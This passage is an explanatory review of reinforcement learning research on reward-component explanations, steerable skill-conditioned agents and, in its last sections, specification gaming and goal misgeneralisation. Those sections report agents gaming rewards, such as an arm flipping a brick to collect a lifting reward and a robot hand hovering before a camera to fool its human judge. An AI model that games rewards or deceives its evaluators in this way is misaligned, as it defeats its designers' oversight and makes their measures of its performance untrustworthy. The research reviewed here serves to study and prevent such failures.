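At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before they saw the move and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy. Only the group that saw both reward bars and heat maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The two groups that saw reward bars, pooled together, also scored higher than the rest (p = 0.012), but one of those two groups had also seen heat maps.

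The explanations did not consistently help people predict the next move, and predictions did not improve over the session. At three of the decisions, the people who saw everything made the worst predictions, while those with no explanation made the best. Some complained about the amount of information. The group that saw everything ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

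The bars revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. The trained agent never seemed to attack its own side if it had another option, yet its bars often showed heavy predicted losses from friendly damage, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training method, which estimated the value of a policy that sometimes acts at random to explore. The random actions stopped after training, but the estimates still included the damage they would have caused. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia". All of them had seen reward bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it, so this is weak evidence that bars help people find faults.

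Reward bars did better when people had to judge an agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities to drive on a highway or play Ms. Pacman. After screening, 127 participants answered questions about the highway agents, such as whether a car prioritized speed or staying in the right lane, and 159 answered questions about the Pacman agents. Some participants watched short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars.

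In both games, people with reward bars answered significantly more questions correctly. For example, one car earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When people saw moments chosen for their importance, 55% of those with bars recognised that the car preferred speed, compared with 26% of those with videos. When the moments were sampled at random, the figures were 44% and 18%. People with bars did not report clearly higher confidence or satisfaction.

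Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars. Someone asked about speed can almost read the answer from a bar that shows a large value for speed. In Pacman, the researchers also determined each agent's preferences partly from its component values, so the bars showed some of the information that defined the correct answers.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports two further studies that combined bars with videos. The videos came from COViz, which shows what happened after the agent's action next to what would have happened after its second choice. To make the second video, the program forces the agent to take its second choice once and then lets it follow its own policy for seven steps. Participants again had to work out the priorities of highway drivers. The first study had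 115 participants after exclusions, each of whom saw one type of explanation. The second had 49, who each saw all three types other than the plain clips.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while bars and videos did not differ significantly. Bars show how much reward the agent expects, and videos show what the expected events look like on the road. In the second study everyone saw the combination last, so practice may explain part of its lead, but the result was nearly the same in the first study, which did not have this problem. Still, 26 of the 49 people who compared the three types of explanation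 ranked the combination last.

Amitai's and Septon's teams both used the hybrid reward architecture, so their bars may have shown what the agent could earn by pursuing one reward alone from then on, rather than what it would earn under its actual policy. Such bars can still indicate the agent's priorities, but they are less reliable as forecasts.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. One explanation split the agent's expected reward into the amount expected at each of the next 40 steps, but did not show where the reward would come from. People who saw it chose the right goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that gain came from an agent trained to lose a life quickly, which people could recognise because it was the only one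 with negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

A video of the agent in a similar past situation worked best, with 53.0% accuracy, compared with 22.5% for a heat map. People were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not match their accuracy. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents included a user study. Many claims about readable explanations have therefore never been tested this way.

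*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studied people who worked with a two-level agent instead of watching one. Over four sessions of a cooperative game, participants who heard explanations improved by 11.2 points per session, those who read them by 8.0, and those who had none by 4.6, but the groups reached about the same peak performance. Explanations may have helped people adapt to the agent sooner, though improvement varied widely within each group. The study did not test reward components.

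### Explanations in words

Some systems also explain an agent's expected rewards in words. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to answer questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. When a user asks what the agent hopes to achieve, one language model reads the existing reward code and splits it into components, such as the error in each lower tank's level. The system then runs a simulation forward, adds up each component and explains the result. In one example, the system explained that the agent first reduced the error in one lower tank and later worked on both.

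TalkToAgent can therefore explain an agent that learned only from a total reward. It takes its component values from a simulation, not from the agent's own estimates, so if the simulator is accurate, the values can be correct even when the agent's estimates are wrong. This makes them more useful for checking the agent's predictions than for finding out what those predictions are. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on users.

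STRAT, described in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026), adds an output to an agent's network instead of using reward components. The output predicts a short text about the agent's situation. The text follows a fixed template that gives the agent's position, the goal, the current subgoal, what the agent is carrying, and whether its last action brought it closer to success. During training, a program writes the correct text from the simulator's data. The prediction is an auxiliary task, so the agent earns no reward for getting it right.

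The researchers tested STRAT on 60 puzzle tasks in which the agent is never told the goal or the rules. It outperformed an otherwise identical agent on all the medium-difficulty tasks and on 40% of the hard ones. Both agents solved the easiest tasks, and neither solved the hardest.

Nasir and colleagues describe the text as a readable account of what the agent believes. That is reasonable for facts such as the agent's position, but the line stating its goal needs more caution. The program takes the correct goal from the task's definition, so the network learns to name the task's goal whether or not the policy is pursuing it. An agent could correctly report that the goal is to stand near a purple square while walking towards something else. Component values are more closely linked to behaviour, because the agent adds them up to choose or improve its actions. The researchers found that facts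 such as the current subgoal were easier to recover from STRAT's internal activity, but this does not establish that the policy used them. They also did not test whether people could predict the agent's behaviour from its text.

### Testing explanations by repair

None of the user studies asked people to repair a faulty agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark called EvalXRL that scores explanation methods by how much they help with repairs. A language model that can write and run code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. It may use the method as often as it likes within a fixed budget, change the code and retrain the agent. The score depends on how much of the lost performance it restores:

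repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

If the broken agent earns 20 points, a healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair has recovered 60 of the 80 lost points, so the score is 0.75. The benchmark limits the main score to values between 0 and 1. It also runs the same repair without any explanation method, and if that repair scores 0.75 too, the explanation did not improve the repair.

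Value decomposition is among the first methods the researchers plan to include. In one of their planned faults, a treasure-hunting agent's reward for large treasures has dropped from 10 to 1.5. In another, the agent's discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99, so a treasure worth 10 that is five steps away has a value of only 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02. Either fault would make the component value for large treasures look too low, and someone who saw only that value might raise the reward when the discount factor was at fault.

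Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They published the design in August 2026, before running the pilot. A language model may make better use of a table of numbers than a person would, so they suggest comparing its results with the judgements of about 12 experienced programmers.

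## Directing a trained agent by changing weights or commanding skills

A person who can see which reward made an agent surface or chase a diver may want to change its choices without retraining it. They could change how much each reward counts or tell it which skill to use. Designers usually have to build in one of these controls before training.

### Separating skills from preferences

*Separating Skills from Preference* (Shapiro and Langley, 2002) gave an early statement of the idea, proposing that a designer should specify what an agent is allowed to do separately from what it prefers. *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes an experiment on a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred cars. A hand-written plan controlled one car. It fixed some responses, such as braking before a collision, and left others open, such as whether to slow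 down or change lanes behind a slower car.

The researchers trained four drivers with this plan, each with a different reward. The "airport driver" lost reward for straying from its target speed, and the "safe driver" lost reward when a collision ahead or behind came closer. The "goldfish driver" lost reward for every manoeuvre, as if it had a fishbowl in the car, and the "reckless driver" gained reward from near misses.

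The four learned clearly different styles. The safe driver kept the longest distance from the car ahead, and the goldfish driver cut in front of other cars least often. The goldfish driver followed other cars more closely than the safe driver did, although its reward didn't include distance. Shapiro and Gervasio explain that a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car in front. The plan kept the reckless driver from ramming the car in front, because the driver's reward affected only the choices the plan left open.

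In this experiment, people wrote the skills, and the rewards expressed only preferences, whereas a skill reward also teaches the agent the skill. Each new preference still required a new training run.

### Reweighting stored values

Byrnes wanted control to work much faster. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, he compared it to steering a car, where the wheels must respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel. Once an overseer dropped a reward component, the system would calculate values as if that component had never existed.

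New weights change only how the agent adds up its stored component values, which still describe the old policy. If the estimates are accurate, an agent that always takes the action with the highest new total will do at least as well under the new weights as the old policy would. But this is only one round of improvement, and finding the best policy for the new weights may take many.

Suppose a submarine has learned only to fight, and a diver is waiting at the end of a side tunnel. Whenever the submarine enters the tunnel, its old policy turns it around to look for sharks, so entering has a rescue value of zero, the same as staying outside. If a person now sets the fight weight to 0 and the rescue weight to 1, the submarine's values still don't favor going in. One action has a higher rescue value than the others only when the submarine is right next to the diver. Each further round of training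 would extend the useful values about one step back towards the entrance.

Byrnes's claim holds up better when the overseer wants to remove a motive. If a plan was attractive only because of a reward that the overseer drops, its value falls at once, however indirectly the plan led to that reward. But the remaining values still describe a policy that the dropped reward helped to shape.

Many agents also have a separate policy network, which the new weights do not change. In SAC-D, the method by MacGlashan and colleagues, this network chooses the actions, so changing a trained agent's weights would have no effect until training resumed. Byrnes acknowledged that the policy would lag behind, but he expected that the agent would reject the old plans it produced out of habit once it compared their values. This works only if the agent checks its values before it acts, which Byrnes thought an advanced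 system would do whenever it came up with a new plan.

One commenter replied that an agent with a model of its environment can adapt instantly, because it can simulate the consequences of its actions and score them with the new weights. Such an agent could find the diver in the tunnel if it looked far enough ahead.

Byrnes also suggested replacing the sum with the minimum, so that the system would act only on plans that do well on every reward. Component values are less suitable for this. Suppose a plan is equally likely to earn 10 from the first reward and 0 from the second, or 0 from the first and 10 from the second. Both component values are 5, so the minimum is 5, even though one of the rewards is always 0.

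### Successor features

An agent can respond to new weights more flexibly if it stores several policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto et al., 2017) presents a method for this. For each policy, the agent learns successor features, which are the expected amounts of each named event, discounted over time. If the reward is a weighted sum of the events, multiplying these amounts by any new weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under those weights.

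In an invented Seaquest example, policy A expects 10 successful fights and 1 rescue, and policy B expects 2 fights and 6 rescues:

| Weight on fights | Weight on rescues | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 8 | A |
| 1 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | Equal |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | B |

The agent does not have to commit itself to A or B for the whole game. In generalised policy improvement, it makes the comparison again at every step and for every action:

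chosen action = the action a with the largest max[Q_A(s, a), Q_B(s, a)]

Both values use the new weights. The submarine might act like A while sharks surround it and like B once they are gone. If the estimates are accurate, the submarine will do at least as well from any situation as the better of the two stored policies, and it may do better than both. Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. This limit tightens as the new weights get closer to weights for which the agent already has a trained policy.

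The method helps little with a skill that no stored policy performs. Suppose someone adds a weight of 100 for surfacing with a third of the oxygen left. If A and B never surface that early, the expected number of such events is zero under each policy, so the new weight contributes 100 × 0 = 0. The reward might affect the submarine's choice if it happened to be one step below the surface, but would give it no reason to start the journey from the sea floor.

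### Agents that take the weights as an input

Another approach is to train one policy for a range of weights. The network receives the weights along with the situation, so it learns π(a | s, w) instead of π(a | s). The weights vary from game to game during training, and a person can set them afterwards. The reward varies with the weights, but ordinary training methods still apply because the network receives the weights as input.

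Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) describe such an agent, CARI, in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, having first presented it in 2021. They worked with the game company Ubisoft, which wanted to test games against many styles of play before release. In their turn-based game, three heroes fight five enemies. CARI has seven weights, including one for stabbing an enemy (from −1 to 3), one for the distance between the heroes (from −3.5 to 3.5) and one for winning (from 0 to 20). The weights are set at random for each training game. To get a "sniper", a designer sets the weight for hitting enemies with shots to its maximum and the weight for stabbing to its minimum.

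A single CARI training run replaced seven separate ones, six for agents with extreme styles and one for an agent trained only to win. The researchers report that CARI could also outperform the separately trained agents at producing those styles. A designer can request any style in between, but still has to find weights that produce the intended behaviour. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) acknowledge in a later paper, *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, that CARI moves this problem to after training and does not remove it.

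Their next agent, CARMI, takes a target as input instead. The target describes behaviour relative to summary data from 25 people who played the game. A target of −1.96 for shooting, for example, means shooting as rarely as the 2.5% of players who shoot least. The agent earns reward for getting closer to its target during a game and loses reward for any distance left at the end.

Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, use targets without human data. In their two-against-two game, six numbers describe a player's behaviour, including the share of points from killing opponents, the share of the map visited and the average distance from the teammate. The agent sees its current numbers and its target, and its reward at each step is:

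reward = λ × (previous distance to target − new distance to target) / length of target vector

A user cannot ask an agent to "visit 40% of the map" by setting a weight. If each new part of the map earns the same reward, an agent that benefits from exploring a little usually benefits from exploring more, until something else becomes more valuable. Cilan and Özgövde trained their own version of CARI for comparison and plotted its behaviour over 1,000 games. Its behaviour clustered near the extremes, while the target-based agent's also covered the middle. However, their version rewarded running statistics at every step instead of the separate events of the original game, so the original CARI might cluster less.

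The target-based agent was most accurate on the numbers describing its score. It was least accurate on distance from its teammate, who had their own target, and it usually moved more than requested. It had no fixed reward for playing well. Total score was just one of the six targets, so a user could ask for an agent that scored nothing, and that would count as success in training.

### Sony's coachable agents

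Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of weights as an input in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, a project at Sony. Their reward has the basic form of a task reward plus weighted skill rewards, which they call style rewards. The task reward stays fixed, and the user sets the weights on the style rewards.

The main test used *Horizon Forbidden West*, a commercial game whose heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines. Eighteen rewards covered fighting at close range, setting traps, using each of six weapons, dealing seven kinds of elemental damage such as fire or shock, and knocking off three kinds of machine parts. In most training battles, only one style was active, with a weight drawn at random from its range. The program also recalculated the reward for every recorded step under four other random settings, so the agent could still learn about archery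 from an arrow it shot during a trap-setting battle. Without this reuse, the agent's win rate and its response to requests both fell sharply.

The researchers tested five trained agents in 57,000 battles against 19 kinds of machine. For most requests, the damage came mainly from the requested source. They also trained specialists for five styles, three chosen because the win rate was fairly low and two because the response to the request was weak. The style score in the table is the share of damage from the requested source or, for canisters, the share of the machine's canisters removed.

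| Requested style | Style score, adjustable agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, adjustable agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-range fighting | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| One weapon (Icestorm Boltblaster) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

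For the first three styles, the adjustable agent's win rate was about three percentage points lower than the specialists'. The shock specialist followed its style more closely than the adjustable agent but lost far more battles. The canister specialist followed its style less closely and also won less often, perhaps because practising other styles helps an agent explore.

Some requests reduce the agent's win rate much more than others. As the researchers raised the weight for close-range fighting, the win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. The agent may have lost more often because it obeyed, since a spear is a poor weapon against some machines. A plot of win rate against style score helps users pick a weight by letting them choose how much success to give up. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, saving tyres or fuel delayed a pit stop by up to 60% but added two to three seconds per lap.

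The agent switched weapons an average of 3.5 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, after a request. It also handled pairs of requests, although training had almost never activated two styles together. When the researchers combined a weapon or traps with a type of elemental ammunition, the requested weapon dominated in 15 of 16 cases and the requested ammunition in 12. Against two of the toughest machines at once, the agent's win rate fell much more than its style score. For the Thunderjaw machine, the win rate dropped from 0.75 to 0.23 and the style score only from 0.77 to 0.69.

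Negative weights also worked. One setting discouraged the agent from using its favourite weapon, the Skykiller. In the racing game, reversing the penalty for tyre wear made the car drift, sliding through corners.

The style score mostly measures the behaviour that earns skill rewards, so a high score does not prove that players would recognise the style. The agent received part-removal rewards for any lost part, whether it detached the part carefully or destroyed it. It used explosive ammunition that often removed several parts at once. When asked to remove parts, it removed about twice as many as in other styles, but asking for one kind of part also tended to increase the removal of the others.

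### Commanding a movement in words

Some styles are hard to write as formulas. *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes style rewards from networks trained on examples of each persona. A user's input scales each reward. The same kind of training can connect a movement to its name, so the user types a command instead of setting a number.

*PADL* (Juravsky, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is such a system for a simulated human figure with a sword and shield. The user gives one command for the task, such as "knock over the blue block", and another for the skill, such as "shield bash to the right". The researchers took 131 clips of recorded movement, about nine minutes in all, and wrote one to four captions for each. An encoder learned to turn each clip and its captions into similar lists of 128 numbers. The policy uses these numbers to determine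 which skill to perform.

During training, a second network, the discriminator, looks at each change of pose and estimates the probability, D, that it came from the clip of the requested skill. The policy's reward is:

skill reward = −log(1 − D)

total reward = skill reward + λ × task reward

A movement that the discriminator rates as 50% convincing earns about 0.69, and one rated 90% convincing earns about 2.3. Here, the weight λ applies to the task reward, and the program adjusts it during training to reach a chosen level of that reward. The designer doesn't have to tune λ by hand but still has to choose the level.

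Juravsky and colleagues trained separate policies for three tasks: facing a direction, going to a place and knocking over an object. A single policy for all three performed poorly. When the user types a task command, a language model answers two multiple-choice questions to select the policy that fits and the object the user means. Each policy took about two and a half days to train on one graphics processor, but following a new command requires no training.

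The figure walked casually when told to "take a leisurely stroll", although no caption contained "leisurely". Mixing the numbers for walking and sprinting produced speeds in between. But small changes in wording could cause mistakes. The figure slashed to the right when told "right slash", but to the left when told "right slash with sword".

To compare versions of the system, the researchers gave captions from the dataset to the figure and measured how many of a clip's poses it came close to within ten seconds. The system did better with their encoder than with numbers taken directly from CLIP, a general model of text and images. The measure ignores the order of the poses, so a figure could score well without performing the whole movement correctly. It also doesn't show how often the system understands a user's own words.

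### Composing skills from an instruction

PADL carries out one task with one object at a time. MaestroMotif, which Klissarov and colleagues built for the dungeon game NetHack, handles instructions with several stages. The researchers described five skills: the Discoverer explores a level, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. Each skill has its own reward, learned from a language model's comparisons, as in the earlier system Motif.

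A language model also writes the code that determines when each skill may start and must stop, and the code for a selector that switches between skills during training. The skills had to be trained together in the same game. The Merchant can learn little until other skills can bring it to a shop, and most skills failed to learn to earn their own rewards when each was trained in a separate game. All five skills share one network, which receives the active skill as an input. Performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer.

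After training, a user describes a task, and the language model writes, tests and revises code for a new selector. The agent then plays without further training. The table shows how often MaestroMotif and three alternatives reached places in the dungeon.

| Agent | Gnomish Mines | Delphi, home of the Oracle | Minetown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaestroMotif | 46% | 29% | 7.2% |
| Motif, trained for each task | 9% | 2% | 0% |
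| Agent trained on task reward and game score | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model choosing every action | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed an average of 0.66 shop transactions, compared with 0.08 for the best alternative. In one longer task, the agent had to alternate between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and had defeated 25 monsters, and then quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8% of attempts. It succeeded in 7.1% and 7.9% of attempts at two similar tasks, while the language-directed alternatives never completed any of the three.

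Motif and the agent trained on task reward and game score benefited from training for each task, which took several days of processor time, but they had to learn everything with a single policy. The language model that chose every action had no such training. MaestroMotif benefited from skills that suited the tests well, such as a Merchant for shop transactions and a Worshipper for checking items at altars. The researchers chose both the skills and the tests, so the results show how useful suitable skills are, but not how the agent would handle tasks its designers had not anticipated. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks cannot be built from a given set of skills, however good the selector is.

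Someone directing MaestroMotif can read the selector before the agent starts and see whether the language model understood the instruction. A weight-conditioned agent has no selector to check, but it can blend styles or follow a single style more or less strongly.

### Steering a network without skill rewards

People can also direct some agents that were trained without skill rewards. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues searched ordinary trained networks for internal units that control particular movements. They recorded the network's activity over five episodes, along with quantities such as speed and turning rate. For each quantity, they chose the unit whose activity had the most similar pattern of fast and slow changes. When a person presses a key to make the agent turn or speed up, the program overrides the matching unit's output. The method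 does not retrain the network or change its reward.

The researchers trained a simulated car in light traffic and tested it on 20 new maps with heavier traffic and obstacles. An agent trained by PPO reached its destination in 75% of trials on its own and in 95% when a person could activate its units. Collisions per trip fell from about 3.4 to 0.05. The five participants also reached the destination in 95% of trips when they did all the driving themselves, but they had to act on about 406 steps per trip, compared with fewer than 3 when they shared control with the agent.

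In another test, a four-legged robot that could not see its surroundings had learned only to walk forward. It travelled 6.6 units of distance through a field of obstacles on its own and 16.9 with a person steering. A robot trained in that field with vision travelled 18.6. A two-legged robot that had also trained only to move forward could crouch, jump and do a backflip when people activated combinations of units.

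A designer who wants to steer an existing robot might therefore not need skill rewards. But Policy Dissection depends on what the network happens to have learned. It finds controls for physical quantities such as speed and height, and a person must then combine them and decide when to use them. "Turn left" is easier to find this way than "rescue divers", which requires a long series of decisions. Li and colleagues tested only continuous movements and networks that receive lists of measurements, so the method might not work for an Atari agent that sees pixels and presses buttons.

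A skill reward can teach behaviour that the task alone would never produce, such as fighting a giant machine with a spear. The agent also practises that behaviour while pursuing its task, so it can learn to recover when the behaviour puts it at a disadvantage. By contrast, training doesn't prepare an ordinary network for someone overriding one of its units, and Li and colleagues warn that their method offers no safety guarantee.

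A four-legged robot trained to follow commands held a requested direction about as accurately when researchers activated a unit in its network as when they used its normal command input. The researchers used the same trained network for both, and set the command input to zero when they activated the unit. Because the network had already learned to turn on command, the comparison does not show that an agent without such training would turn as precisely, and it does not settle which approach gives more precise control.

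## When learned behaviour departs from the named skill

Raising the weight on a named skill has the intended effect only if the agent has learned that skill. The main objection to skill rewards is that the name describes what the designer reinforced, which may not be what the agent learned. The agent may exploit a fault in the reward function. Even if the function is correct, the agent may earn the reward by following an accidental cue, or learn a goal that matched the skill only during training.

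### The brick that the robot flipped

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They added rewards for parts of the task to guide the arm. At each step, it received a reward of 0.125 if its fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 if it had lifted the brick and 1 if it had stacked it.

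The lifting reward was meant to identify a grasp. It required the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers described as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While designing the rewards, however, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies as the underside. The underside normally rests on the table but faces upwards when the brick is upside down, so the arm learned to collect the reward by flipping the brick over.

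In a log of rewards by skill, grasping would have appeared to be going well. The researchers found the fault because the robot's behaviour looked wrong.

The arm also learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In another case, it kept hold of the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Measuring the height correctly would not have fixed either problem, since the arm really was grasping the brick.

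Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description of a stacked brick would require its top to be above its underside, and its underside to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily miss one of these conditions. A better training method may also find a complicated exploit that a weaker one would miss, so improving the method can make an old reward function unsafe. Human judgement doesn't always prevent exploits either. In another grasping task, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it.

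### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The Pong agents earned points by returning the ball, as intended, so the reward was not at fault. But they worked out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, a cue that could disappear. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this dependence using SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read.

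A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. It then calculates relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, using formulas chosen by people. A small neural network learns to use these facts to choose actions, and a program converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of simple comparisons. A person can explain an action by following the comparisons that led to it.

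In this example, the tree chose the action by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and that of the ball was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

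To check this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents fell to roughly the level of random play. This confirmed the problem that the decision tree had suggested and that heat maps of the ordinary agents had not clearly shown.

The researchers corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could see the opponent, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible.

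Delfosse and colleagues also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. They report that agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent, but give no scores for this test. An agent that copied the opponent's height would also have stayed close to the ball, so it could have earned most of the extra reward without changing its strategy. Removing the opponent from the inputs is a more dependable fix, but it works only if the inputs are readable and someone knows which one is misleading.

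### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The Pong agents could no longer play when the opponent disappeared. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, an agent stays competent in new conditions but uses its abilities to pursue a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning agents, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

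In a well-known example, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "collect the coin" and "go right" would both have been accurate names for the reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

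In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The goal "find the yellow line" had not specified whether colour or shape mattered more.

A third agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they had never earned a reward. Adding a reward for keys, as a designer might well do to speed up learning, would have given it another reason to hoard them.

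More varied training can help, though the amount of variation an agent needs depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, they had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

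The researchers also found that the CoinRun agent's two networks had learned different goals. The policy had learned to move right, while the value network had learned to favour a location. Someone who inspects an agent such as SAC-D through its component values could therefore read the value network's goal correctly and still be wrong about the policy's.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

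In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether people can predict such departures. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, covering three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which produced 96 more. Another 190 agents trained with an irrelevant object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. In the tests, each agent played 100 games with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes it had never seen.

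The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using the same kind of model that links scores to choices in reward learning. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the choices in the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, but not always. Two agents were given rewards of the same form, "reach this red shape". The one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

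Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

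To explain these patterns, the researchers built a simple model called latent policy gradients. It gives every colour and shape a value and adds these up to get the value of an object. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a target. As an invented example, suppose the target is 4 and the agent learns about every feature equally quickly:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
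|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 2 when its training begins, because the agent values red. It needs only 2 more points, and training adds one to red and one to cross. After training, the agent reaches red crosses reliably, but it would choose a blue diamond, worth 2, over a blue cross, worth 1.

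The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 settings shared by all the agents, it predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the latest training goal. Ignoring the order of the goals reduced accuracy only to 87.10%, so order mattered much less overall than it did in some individual cases. The researchers had fitted the model to these same agents, but its predictions were almost as good for training histories they had left out.

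When an agent is trained with skill rewards, its latest reward function is an incomplete guide to its goals. Performance usually dropped when Brown and Young switched an agent to a new object, but sometimes it didn't, because the agent already valued one of the object's features. An engineer who saw high rewards right after a switch could mistake an old preference for a newly learned skill.

The experiments used one kind of network, one training method and one type of maze, with one training run per agent, so the preference for shape may not hold for other networks. A skill such as rescuing divers also takes many steps, so adding up the values of a few visible features may not describe it well.

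### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a more general reason to expect such departures. He argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent, meaning that training on a reward does not normally make the agent value the reward itself. His argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which use rewards to make some actions more likely and others less so.

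Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training has had no such motive to strengthen. The robot might later understand how the button works and still have no motive to press it.

Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for earning reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek the goal. Both earn the same reward, so the result depends on how the network learns, as it did with Brown and Young's diamonds and crosses.

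Turner's argument is compatible with reward hacking. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he explains that he was asking whether agents come to value the reward signal itself. An arm that flips a brick has found an unintended way to earn reward, but it may have no goal that involves the signal.

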